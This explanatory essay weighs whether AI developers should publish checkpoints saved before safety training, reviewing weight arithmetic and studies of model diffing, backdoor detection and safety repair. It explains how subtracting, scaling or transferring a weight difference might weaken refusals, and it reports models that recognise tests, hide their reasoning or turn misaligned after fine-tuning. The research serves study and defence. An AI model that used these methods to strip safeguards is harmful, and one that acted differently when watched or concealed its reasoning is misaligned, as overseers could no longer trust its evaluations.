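# Should AI developers publish the checkpoints made before safety training?

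## What are intermediate checkpoints, and what does subtracting two of them show?

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and nearly everything it can do is stored in a long list of numbers called its weights. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, described weights in a July 2024 report on open models as the numbers that turn a given input into an output. Small models have a few billion weights, and the largest open ones have a trillion or more. During training, the developer sets the weights by running the program on examples, measuring how far off the output was, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this many times.

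During training, the developer saves copies of all the model's weights, partly in case of a crash and partly to test the model's progress. Each copy is a checkpoint, and one saved before the end of training is an intermediate checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its AI model Claude Sonnet 5 uses the word "snapshots" for the same thing.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its training data and code may stay private, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), and most developers of open-weight models publish only the final model. A developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can recall copies of a model, or of any checkpoint released with it, once others have downloaded them.

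### The usual order of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published every stage of it. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantities in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes and generates.

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, teaches the model to predict the next token across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. In mid-training, the model trains on 100 billion tokens that the developers chose to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering. Olmo 3 then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to get it used to long documents. The result is the base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions of the same kind, since both are plausible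 continuations of the text. It does not reliably follow instructions and has no habit of refusing them.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three steps:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers.
- In preference training, it sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one.
- In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

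Post-training took much less time than producing the base model. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took roughly 56 days to make, of which about 47 went to the base model and nine to post-training. The two stages overlap somewhat, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included some instruction data and worked reasoning in the base model's mid-training, so even the base model had been trained on a little of what an assistant does.

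### Where safety training enters

Safety training is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. The Olmo 3 recipe has no separate stage for it. For the smaller reasoning model, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million prompts in supervised fine-tuning (4%) concerned safety. In preference training the share was 6%. The reinforcement learning data covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, but had no safety category.

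That small share has a large effect. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Latif, Dailey and colleagues put harmful requests to twelve published checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3 model and had another AI model judge the answers. On one of their two benchmarks, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 8.9% for the reasoning version and 3.0% for the version that answers directly. Preference training then raised the rate in both versions. Reinforcement learning partly reversed that rise in the direct version, which finished at 3.9%, while the reasoning version finished at 7.6%. So most of the drop came in the first step of post-training, and the last checkpoint was not always the safest.

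Developers tend to teach refusing and helping together, rather than teaching safety separately at the end, partly because a model trained only on refusals learns to refuse too much. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) gave an assistant with 8 billion weights extra training on harmful prompts alone, and its refusals of plain, harmless requests rose from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. When they alternated the harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked suspicious, the rate fell to between 14% and 17%, still well above the original 4.5%.

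Mixing makes safety training hard to study by itself, because there may never be a moment when the model is a competent assistant and has had no safety training. A developer who wants such a model has to build one deliberately. This helpful-only model follows instructions but has no training to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic ran its automated tests of biological risk on several snapshots of Claude Sonnet 5 and on a helpful-only version, then reported the highest score from any of them as an estimate of the most the model could do. The system card for a sibling model, Claude Opus 5, reports that in a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run one by itself, while the fully trained version refused.

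A helpful-only model is a much better assistant than a base model, which matters a great deal to someone with bad intentions. People sometimes treat the two as the same thing because neither has learned to refuse. An experimental version of Olmo 3 gives a rough illustration of the difference. It went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on general requests, skipping the other steps. Latif and colleagues found that it gave unsafe answers 55.7% of the time, compared with 39.0% for the base model. This version had plausibly learned to answer what people asked, but little about when not to.

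A pre-safety checkpoint is any checkpoint the developer saved before applying or completing safety training. The definition has to be loose because developers add some safeguards much earlier. For example, they can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. If a developer has done this, the base model already has the safeguard, so comparing it with the final model would not show what the filtering changed.

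### The weight difference

Two checkpoints from the same training run have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so anyone can subtract one from the other, number by number. Call the earlier checkpoint B and the final model A. The weight difference is

D = A − B

Here is an invented model with three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the final model | 0.70 | −1.25 | 1.60 |
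| B, the earlier checkpoint | 0.50 | −1.20 | 2.00 |
| D = A − B | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.40 |

D is the net change in each weight between the two checkpoints. Training after B raised the first weight, barely changed the second and lowered the third a lot. In a real model, D has billions of entries, and none of them is labelled. To learn how the change affected the model's behaviour, a researcher still has to run A and B and compare them, or alter some of the weights and see what happens.

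Now suppose someone wants to undo the later training and subtracts D from A. The first weight goes back to 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, the second to −1.20 and the third to 2.00. That is B. It must be, whatever the numbers, because

A − D = A − (A − B) = B

Apart from rounding errors, subtracting all of D from A reproduces B, which the developer had already published. Someone who wanted the model as it stood before safety training could have downloaded B instead. A developer also can't keep B private by publishing only the difference D for researchers, because anyone who also has A can calculate B.

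Developers already do arithmetic on weights. Ettinger and colleagues made their larger base model by averaging the last three checkpoints of its final stage, and they made one of their fine-tuned models by blending two separate training runs. D is interesting because people can use it in three ways that produce something other than B.

One option is to subtract only half of D from A, which gives 0.60, −1.225 and 1.80, the midpoint between the two checkpoints. No developer trained or tested that model. It might keep much of the skill that post-training added while losing some of the refusals, a combination that neither A nor B has.

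Another is to go past B by subtracting D from A twice, which gives 0.30, −1.15 and 2.40. This point is as far from B as A is, but in the opposite direction. If the later training moved the model towards refusing, a model at this point might be less inclined to refuse than B, which had never learned to.

The last use is to apply D to a different model. If model C has the same architecture and the weights 0.90, −1.00 and 1.10, subtracting D gives 0.70, −0.95 and 1.50. Unlike B, this result may not already be public, because the developer of C may never have published an earlier checkpoint. This is also the only one of these uses in which one developer's release could weaken another developer's safeguards.

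*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) used the term "task vector" for the difference in weights between a model fine-tuned on one task and the model it started from. It found that applying a task vector with its sign reversed (negation) could weaken the behaviour it carried. Only experiments, not the algebra, can show whether something similar holds for safety training. A task vector comes from training on a single task, whereas D for a commercial assistant reflects everything its developer did to the model after B.

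### Four pairs a developer might publish

How much ends up in D depends on which B the developer releases. Four cases cover most of what happens in practice:

- the base model and the final model
- the last pre-safety checkpoint and the final model
- a checkpoint from every stage
- the model before and after a later correction

With the base model as B, D contains the whole of post-training: following instructions, the format of a conversation, extra mathematics and coding, tone, and safety somewhere among them. Suppose instead that the developer taught instruction following first and safety afterwards, and saved a checkpoint P in between. The full difference then splits into two parts:

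A − B = (P − B) + (A − P)

Most of the change unrelated to safety training happens between the base model (B) and the last checkpoint before safety training (P). If the developer publishes P, anyone can exclude that change by subtracting P from the final model (A). The difference, A − P, covers all of safety training, which no later starting point would do. It also includes any other training the developer did afterward. Publishing a checkpoint from every stage would make it possible to separate that later training. For example, four checkpoints (base, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and final) give six possible differences, including one for each single stage.

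In a recipe like Olmo 3's, the first batch of post-training data includes safety prompts, so the last checkpoint trained without them is the base model, and the first two pairs on the list are the same. The pairs differ only for developers who keep safety training separate or leave it until late. For those developers, P is close to a helpful-only model, so the checkpoint that is most informative about safety training is also likely to be the most useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

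Even when two checkpoints closely bracket safety training, their difference D is not a "safety component" that someone could remove whole. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues studied two kinds of weight difference in five Llama and Qwen models. One was between the base model and the released assistant. The other, narrower one was between the base model and a version they trained only on safe responses. Even the narrower difference did not isolate a part of the weights specific to safety. The directions in which either difference was largest also made later training more effective, whether that training taught mathematics or harmful answers. The researchers conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. Their models were small, with at most 7 billion weights, and they tested whether safety can be separated out, not whether subtracting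 all of D would damage it.

Unlike the other pairs, the pair before and after a correction can become public without the developer ever deciding to release an intermediate checkpoint. A developer releases a model, finds a flaw, trains the model further and releases the improved version. People who downloaded the old version still have it, so both are public. Ettinger and colleagues did something close to this when they extended the reinforcement learning of their larger reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300 and published the result as Olmo 3.1. They wanted better reasoning and instruction following, and both improved. The model's score on their safety tests also rose, from 68.8 to 83.6, although the training data had no safety category. The difference between two such versions can therefore include a sizeable change in safety that the developer wasn't aiming for.

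### Marginal risk

The release of a pre-safety checkpoint should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with what is available. Many of these checkpoints answer harmful requests, but plenty of base models are already public, and people can fine-tune a published final model until its safeguards are gone. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) brought the idea of marginal risk into the debate about open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. The NTIA adopted a similar test a few months later and added a condition directly relevant to checkpoints, that the risk must also exceed that of weights already released.

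An intermediate checkpoint is therefore compared with the final model, which is already public, along with every other public model and every known way of removing safeguards. The NTIA's test comes with a warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. A low marginal risk is a reason to worry less about a particular release, but that risk can rise as models improve, because an early checkpoint of a very capable model may be more dangerous than anything else available.

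Given that the final weights will be public, the developer must decide whether also publishing earlier checkpoints, especially those from just before safety training, would teach researchers enough to justify the added risk.

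## What can researchers learn from earlier checkpoints that the final model cannot tell them?

A researcher who has only the final model can measure its behavior, but often can't tell which part of training caused it. For example, if a model guesses that someone is testing it, it may have learned to do so from web pages in pretraining, from the example answers it imitated later, or from the rewards at the end. Earlier checkpoints let the researcher run the same test at several points in training and see where the result changes.

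### When a behaviour appears

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

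They looked for evaluation awareness in two sizes of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion weights, at four checkpoints each. They gave every checkpoint 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty, collected three answers to each, and had another AI model score how far each answer showed awareness of a test. This is the share of answers that scored above zero:

| Checkpoint | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
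|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

In both model sizes, the share of answers showing awareness rises sharply at supervised fine-tuning, but only the larger model ends well above that level. Someone with only the final 32-billion-parameter model would have found a rate of 6.1%, without knowing that more than a third of it came from the last stage of training. Nearly all of the rise is in the lowest category, "weak or ambiguous" awareness, so it is milder than it looks. Answers with a higher score became rarer in the larger model, falling from about 0.5% to 0.1%.

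Heidari and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. They found a pattern that distinguished prompts mentioning a real user from prompts mentioning an AI evaluator, then checked whether the same pattern separated ordinary conversations from test questions. It already did so to some extent in the base models. Supervised fine-tuning sharpened the separation and changed the pattern, which barely changed after that. On a scale where 1 means identical, the patterns from the three later checkpoints scored 0.998 or above against one another, but only 0.72 (smaller model) and 0.83 (larger model) against the base model's.

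The models seem to have learned to tell tests from ordinary use during pretraining and started talking about the difference during post-training. I would treat the pretraining claim as tentative, because test questions also differ from everyday chat in topic and style. The pattern also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

Checkpoints from the end of each stage can show that supervised fine-tuning caused the jump, but not when in the stage it happened. Ettinger and colleagues also released checkpoints from within the stages. An outside account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, cbai-eval-awareness, later posted *OLMo-3-32B SFT*. Its model card describes a rerun of the first 100 steps of the 32-billion-parameter model's supervised fine-tuning, with copies saved at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 to trace when the model starts to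 mention tests. The card gives no results and no reason for the retraining, but the institute's own checkpoints were probably too far apart.

The rerun was possible because the institute had published the starting weights, the data and the order in which the model saw it. A developer who publishes all that doesn't need to publish every checkpoint, because outsiders with enough computing power can recreate the missing ones. Without the data, they would have to rely on whatever checkpoints the developer chose to release.

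Developers of closed models can run such comparisons themselves or invite outsiders to run them. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes work with OpenAI on its reasoning model o3, in which some alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness. The work also compared early and late checkpoints from an experimental reinforcement learning run. Outsiders cannot repeat that comparison because neither checkpoint is public.

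Another reason to follow this behaviour through training, according to OpenAI, is that a model may stop putting it into readable words. If that happens, the final model's written reasoning could look clean while an earlier checkpoint's would not. *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, follows four public Olmo 3 checkpoints to see whether the model's written reasoning honestly reflects how it reached its answers. Post-training directly changed how honest the reasoning was, sometimes for the worse, and not in a steady direction.

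### New behaviour, or old behaviour coming back

When researchers fine-tune an assistant on code with security holes, it can start giving hostile or toxic answers in conversations unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning may have taught the model something new, or it may have weakened the earlier post-training and allowed the base model's tendencies to return. Both explanations predict the same bad answers, so researchers need to compare the misbehaving model with the base model to tell which is right.

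*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model: the base model, the released assistant, and the assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. One test measured the probability each version assigned to a reply in which an AI wishes it could kill people who threaten it. The released assistant assigned it a much lower probability than the base model and the fine-tuned assistant, which assigned it similar probabilities.

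In another test, Giordani averaged each version's activations on insecure code and drew a line from the base model's average to the assistant's. The misaligned model's activations were near the assistant's end of the line early in its processing and moved towards the base model's end later. Giordani also found that one of the main differences between the base model and the assistant on insecure code closely resembled the main difference on toxic text. If a single mechanism suppresses both, and training on insecure code damaged it, the model would also become more likely to produce toxic text.

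The results favour the second explanation but don't rule out the first. A line between two models can show how far a third has moved back along it, but not whether the third has also changed in other ways. There is some evidence that it has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, reports that researchers have traced misaligned behaviour to features that are more active in the fine-tuned model than in the one it came from. This seems more like fine-tuning strengthening something than wearing something away, though it could do both.

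The base model is also an awkward reference point, because it differs from the released assistant in everything that post-training changed. A checkpoint that could already follow instructions but had no safety training would give a cleaner test. If the misaligned model resembled that checkpoint, this would be much stronger evidence that it had lost the effects of its safety training than a resemblance to the base model would be.

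### Does alignment from pretraining last?

Most work on making models behave well happens in post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examined whether developers could start earlier. The hypothesis was that a model learns how AI systems are supposed to behave partly by reading about them, so training it on stories about treacherous AI might make it more treacherous.

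They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One had ordinary web data and another had the same data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two had ordinary data plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then asked the base models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. One set of scenarios matched the invented documents, and the other covered topics for which they had written none:

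| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, which combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training, each with some safety examples. The effect of pretraining persisted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the matching scenarios, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI.

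The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI provides the best argument for keeping the earlier checkpoints. After post-training, it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary data. A researcher with only the finished models might conclude that such documents simply improve alignment. The base checkpoints show that the documents made the model slightly worse at first, and that post-training then reversed the order. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

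Earlier checkpoints also made the research cheaper. Each full run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 AI chips. For the baseline, the team reused a pretraining checkpoint from an earlier project, Deep Ignorance. They started further experiments from the same checkpoint, adding the invented documents only in mid-training or only in a final billion tokens after mid-training. The version that saw them only in the final billion tokens made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen them throughout. A lab that can't afford to pretrain a model could still run this kind of experiment if someone had published a checkpoint to start from.

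These were small models answering two-choice questions, and the team didn't repeat whole runs to see how much results vary by chance. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which leading developers now use heavily. It is an open question whether the effect would persist after reinforcement learning, and answering it requires checkpoints from before and after that stage.

### Finding changes nobody announced

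The studies discussed so far each began with a behaviour to look for. Model diffing instead compares two models to find what changed between them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) argues for this approach as a way to find "unknown unknowns", tendencies that no existing test covers because nobody thought of them.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, worked directly with the weight difference. Much of a language model consists of tables of weights, or matrices, that multiply the activations passing through them. If x is a list of activations entering one such matrix, the outputs of the final model and the earlier one differ by

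W_A x − W_B x = (W_A − W_B) x = D x

where D is the weight difference for that matrix. D therefore tells a researcher how this part of the model will respond differently to any input, including inputs nobody has thought to try. The researchers used a standard mathematical method to find the directions in which D changes the output most, and found that these often corresponded to behaviours the model had learned in fine-tuning.

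This is useful for finding backdoors, hidden phrases that make a model drop its safeguards. Testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to come across it. Across nine sets of backdoored models, the method flagged 93% to 100% of answers to prompts containing the phrase, and fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. The researchers then examined three commercial or research assistants with 7 or 8 billion weights, from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. They found several priorities that they believe nobody had documented, including Chinese ideological content, emoji and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They could check their findings against the training data only for OLMo, because its developer had published the data. The same directions also helped them get around some safeguards.

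Zhong and Raghunathan provide the most direct evidence in these studies of what comparison with the earlier checkpoint adds, because they also tried the method on the final weights alone. Detection was still perfect for some models but close to random for others, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which kind of model they had.

Other methods need less access. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared only the scores that two models give to each possible next token. For a token v after some text x, the change is

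Δ(v, x) = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the base model

Researchers ran the earlier checkpoint and the fine-tuned model on ordinary web text, noted which tokens' scores had risen most at each point, and counted which tokens recurred most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in text about something else. This change can show up in the count even when it is far too small to affect what the model writes.

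In a model where other researchers had planted hidden biases, the method picked out words related to more than a third of the biases in a single pass, with no hints about what to look for. That gives an auditor a helpful start, because some teams had failed to uncover such biases after tens of hours of work. But the method found no trace of most of the biases.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using only their answers to 1,000 real user prompts. AI tools described how the answers differed. The newer version put tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and used equations in about twice as many. Google had documented neither change. Both are harmless, but a customer whose software processes those answers might want to know about them.

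The same approach failed on a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. It correctly detected that the model's answers had become shorter and worse, but it missed the assumption because the model almost never expressed it on those prompts. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

We can't tell from the published results how much more an auditor finds with a model's weights than with its answers alone. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers score some methods by how many suspicious inputs they catch and others by how well an AI tool describes a whole model, and these scores can't be converted into each other. Many of the test models are also easy cases, because researchers usually make them by fine-tuning on one narrow subject, which is much easier to detect than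 a commercial developer's mixture of thousands.

### Repairing damaged safety

The weight difference can also help restore safety. People often fine-tune an open-weight assistant for their own tasks, such as answering questions in Hindi or writing code, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. Retraining for safety takes time and data, so two groups have tried adding a ready-made set of weight changes instead.

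Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, called their method RESTA. Let F be the fine-tuned model with damaged safety, and S a "safety vector" that holds the changes safety training made. The repaired model is

R = F + γS

where γ sets how much of S to add. It is Ilharco and colleagues' task arithmetic from the previous section, with a plus sign.

S was difficult to obtain. The researchers wanted the previous section's A − P, the change since the last checkpoint before safety training, because the difference between the base model and the aligned assistant includes helpfulness as well as safety. They had no such checkpoint for Llama 2, the model they were using, so they made a substitute by training the safety out of a copy of the assistant, and subtracted that copy from the original.

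Researchers tested RESTA on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 assistant after fine-tuning it for five different jobs, and had GPT-4 judge its answers to harmful questions. When the fine-tuning changed only a few weights, RESTA cut the share of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1%, averaged over three existing benchmarks. When it changed all the weights, the share fell from 9.2% to about 1.5%. Performance on the jobs themselves dropped by around 2.4% and 0.5%, respectively.

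Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, found a higher price on newer models. They argue that a safety vector also contains changes that make the model worse at other things. Their method keeps only the part of the vector that lines up with the strongest patterns in the aligned model's activations when it refuses harmful requests. They report refusals rather than harmful answers, so higher is better. These are their results for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 assistant that they had fine-tuned to sort news stories by subject:

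| Version | Correctly sorted stories | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals, HarmfulQA | Refusals, CATQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 86% | 4% | 49% | 12% |
| After RESTA | 69% | 51% | 91% | 72% |
| After LSSF | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On another sorting task, RESTA lowered the same model's accuracy from 63% to 25%, while LSSF left it at 64%. RESTA did much better on a Qwen model, restoring most refusals with little or no loss of accuracy on the news task. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety occupies a part of the weights separate from general ability, which is hard to reconcile with what Ponkshe and colleagues found.

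Neither group needed the developer to publish anything beyond the final model. Zhou and colleagues built their safety vector in much the same way as Bhardwaj and colleagues, from an unsafe copy they made themselves. A real pre-safety checkpoint might give a more accurate vector, because the changes that break safety training may not be the exact reverse of the changes that put it in. But vectors made from unsafe copies already work reasonably well.

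### Which studies needed what

For each of the main studies, the table lists the checkpoints compared, the least access the study would have needed, and whether a small model would have been enough. "Hosted" means that the developer runs the model and the researcher only sends it prompts.

| Study | What it compared | Least access needed | Would a small model do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidari and colleagues | Four stages of Olmo 3 | Weights for the activations, hosted for the answers | Not for the late rise |
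| cbai-eval-awareness | Five early steps of one stage | Starting weights, data and recipe | Perhaps |
| Giordani | Base, assistant and misaligned models | Weights | Probably |
| Tice and colleagues | Base and post-trained models | Weights, to continue training | Yes, it used one |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Base and fine-tuned models | Weights | For the method, not for an audit |
| Kocher and colleagues | Base and fine-tuned models | Hosted, with token scores | For the method, not for an audit |
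| Kempf and colleagues | Two versions of a model | Hosted | For the method, not for an audit |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | Assistant and a home-made unsafe copy | Weights of the final model | Yes, both used one |

Weights matter most to researchers who want to study a model's internals or train it further. A developer could share them only with chosen researchers, but public weights let anyone repeat the work. Hosted access to old versions would be enough for much of the other research. It would have been enough for the Gemini comparison and the table of Olmo 3's remarks about tests, and for Diff Mining too if the developer showed token scores, which many don't.

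Small models are very useful for understanding a mechanism or trying out a method. Emergent misalignment also shows up in a model with 7 billion weights, which Kempf and colleagues used as one of their test cases, so Giordani's question probably didn't require one with 32 billion. But small models don't help researchers audit a particular large model, and they can mislead about behaviour that depends on size. If the Allen Institute had published stage-by-stage checkpoints only for its smaller Olmo 3 model, nobody outside the institute would have seen that the larger one mentions tests much more often after the last stage.

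Most of the value in these studies came from base models, checkpoints at the end of each stage, and older versions of released models. None of the studies used a large model's last checkpoint before safety training, partly because hardly any are available. Two would clearly have benefited from such a checkpoint. Giordani's could have used it as a better reference point than the base model, and RESTA had to build an imitation of one. A checkpoint from a small model, which is the least risky kind to publish, would have been enough for both.

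## Can subtracting weights undo safety training?

Researchers first subtracted weights to make models behave better. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues wanted to remove unwanted behaviour with little compute, so they trained a copy of a model to behave badly, measured how its weights had changed, and applied the opposite change to the original model.

### Removing toxic text from GPT-2

Let M be the weights of a pretrained model and F the weights of a copy after fine-tuning on a single task. The task vector is

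T = F − M

and negation produces a new model

N = M − kT

where k is a positive number that sets how far to go. Ilharco and colleagues chose k by testing on data they had set aside.

The subtraction starts from M because subtracting T from F would only give back M. N therefore lies beyond the pretrained model, like the point past B in the earlier toy example.

For the language test, the team used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model with fewer than a billion weights. They fine-tuned a copy on toxic online comments until 57% of its output was toxic, then subtracted the task vector from the original. They checked for damage using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 16 means the model is about as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely options.

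| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Original, changed by a random vector of similar size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Original minus the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Negation cut toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8% and raised perplexity slightly, from 16.4 to 16.9. It did better on both measures than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, the obvious alternative. The random vector had no effect, so the improvement came from the direction of the change and not just from disturbing the weights. Training the model directly to make toxic comments less likely eliminated toxic output, but it raised perplexity above ten billion, which means the model could no longer write coherently.

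The image test used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. In the largest version, ViT-L/14, negation lowered average accuracy on eight targeted tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on a control task, sorting photographs of everyday objects, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Two smaller versions lost about as much as the largest on the control task, but they lost 24 and 34 points on the targeted tasks, compared with 46 for the largest, so negation didn't get weaker as models grew, at least over this range.

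Ilharco and colleagues also measured the angles between task vectors and found that most pairs were nearly perpendicular. The main exceptions were similar tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. This helps explain why negation did so little damage, since subtracting one vector barely moves the model along the others. Negation should work less well for a behaviour whose vector overlaps with those of useful skills.

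### From toxic text to refusals

Suppose someone applied the same method to safety training. The last checkpoint before safety training, P, would replace the pretrained model, and the final model, A, would replace the fine-tuned copy. Negation would give a model whose weights lie on the opposite side of P from A.

There may be little to gain from pushing the weights past the checkpoint made before safety training. That checkpoint already answers most of what people ask, and going further could easily make it less capable without making it much more willing to answer. GPT-2, by contrast, wrote some toxic text to begin with, so there was something to remove.

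Undoing safety training also requires preserving more of the model's abilities. The less toxic GPT-2 only had to keep writing fluent text, which a perplexity score checks reasonably well. Someone who wants dangerous help needs a model that can still follow long instructions and reason about a hard problem, and those abilities could get much worse while perplexity barely changed.

Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, repeated the toxicity experiment on a newer and larger model, the 7-billion-weight base version of Llama 2. They measured toxicity on two benchmarks and ability on four control tasks. Lower toxicity and higher ability are better:

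| Version of Llama 2 | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Control tasks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| After plain negation | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| After negating only the part unique to toxicity | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |

Plain negation hardly helped on ToxiGen. It removed about two thirds of the toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, but the average score on the control tasks fell by 12%. School mathematics was unaffected, while the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 39.0 to 30.1. Scores on general knowledge and on question answering in several languages each fell by around four points.

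Damirchi and colleagues think the problem is that a model trained on toxic text also learns things it would have learned from almost any text, and negation removes those too. To test this, they compared the toxic task vector with vectors from seven unrelated fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, including one trained on physics. They removed what the vectors had in common from the toxic vector and negated the rest. Toxicity then fell much further on both benchmarks, and scores on the control tasks fell by less than two points.

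This suggests that plain negation worked poorly partly because of the technique, so it would be unwise to rely on that result as a permanent obstacle. But the researchers created the vector deliberately, by training on one kind of text, and they measured toxicity rather than refusals. The difference in weights between a commercial assistant and its base model is much more of a mixture.

### What the difference from the base model contains

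Some developers use the weight difference between a base model and its official assistant for a purpose unrelated to safety. *Chat Vector* (2023) adds this difference to a copy of the base model that has had extra pretraining in a new language. The addition turns the copy into an assistant in that language without training it on instruction data.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) applies the method to two Qwen3 models after further pretraining on Cantonese text and material about Hong Kong. Both models became usable assistants through addition alone. On a Cantonese benchmark, the 8-billion-weight model scored 3.18% higher than Qwen's official assistant. The 30-billion-weight model scored 2.55% lower, mostly because it did worse on questions in English.

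If adding the difference between the two checkpoints' weights turns a model into an assistant, subtracting it should reverse that. Subtracting part of it to weaken refusals would also weaken the model's ability to follow instructions, which is the main reason to prefer an assistant to a base model.

Safety may occupy an identifiable part of the difference that someone could subtract by itself. Ponkshe and colleagues ran four experiments to look for such a part in their five Llama and Qwen models. They used singular value decomposition to rank directions by how much the weights had changed along them between each base model and its assistant. They repeated the weight analysis with their narrower, safety-only difference.

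The researchers fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the main directions of the difference. Keeping these directions made both kinds of training more effective than keeping random ones, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered more for the harmful training. The advantage over random directions was sometimes small. Harmful training raised the smallest Llama model's harmfulness score from 2.80 to 4.07 on a five-point scale. With three quarters of the directions kept, the score was 3.66 for the main directions and 3.56 for random ones.

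Next they fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the weight change along the main directions. They hoped to remove the harmfulness and keep the mathematical ability, but both declined together. Deleting the main directions hurt mathematical ability more than deleting random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

These experiments could have failed because the team was looking in the wrong directions. So they also compared whole weight changes with each other, without assuming where safety would be. For two changes V and W, they calculated

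overlap = (sum of the squared cosines between each main direction of V and each main direction of W) ÷ (number of main directions in V or W, whichever is smaller)

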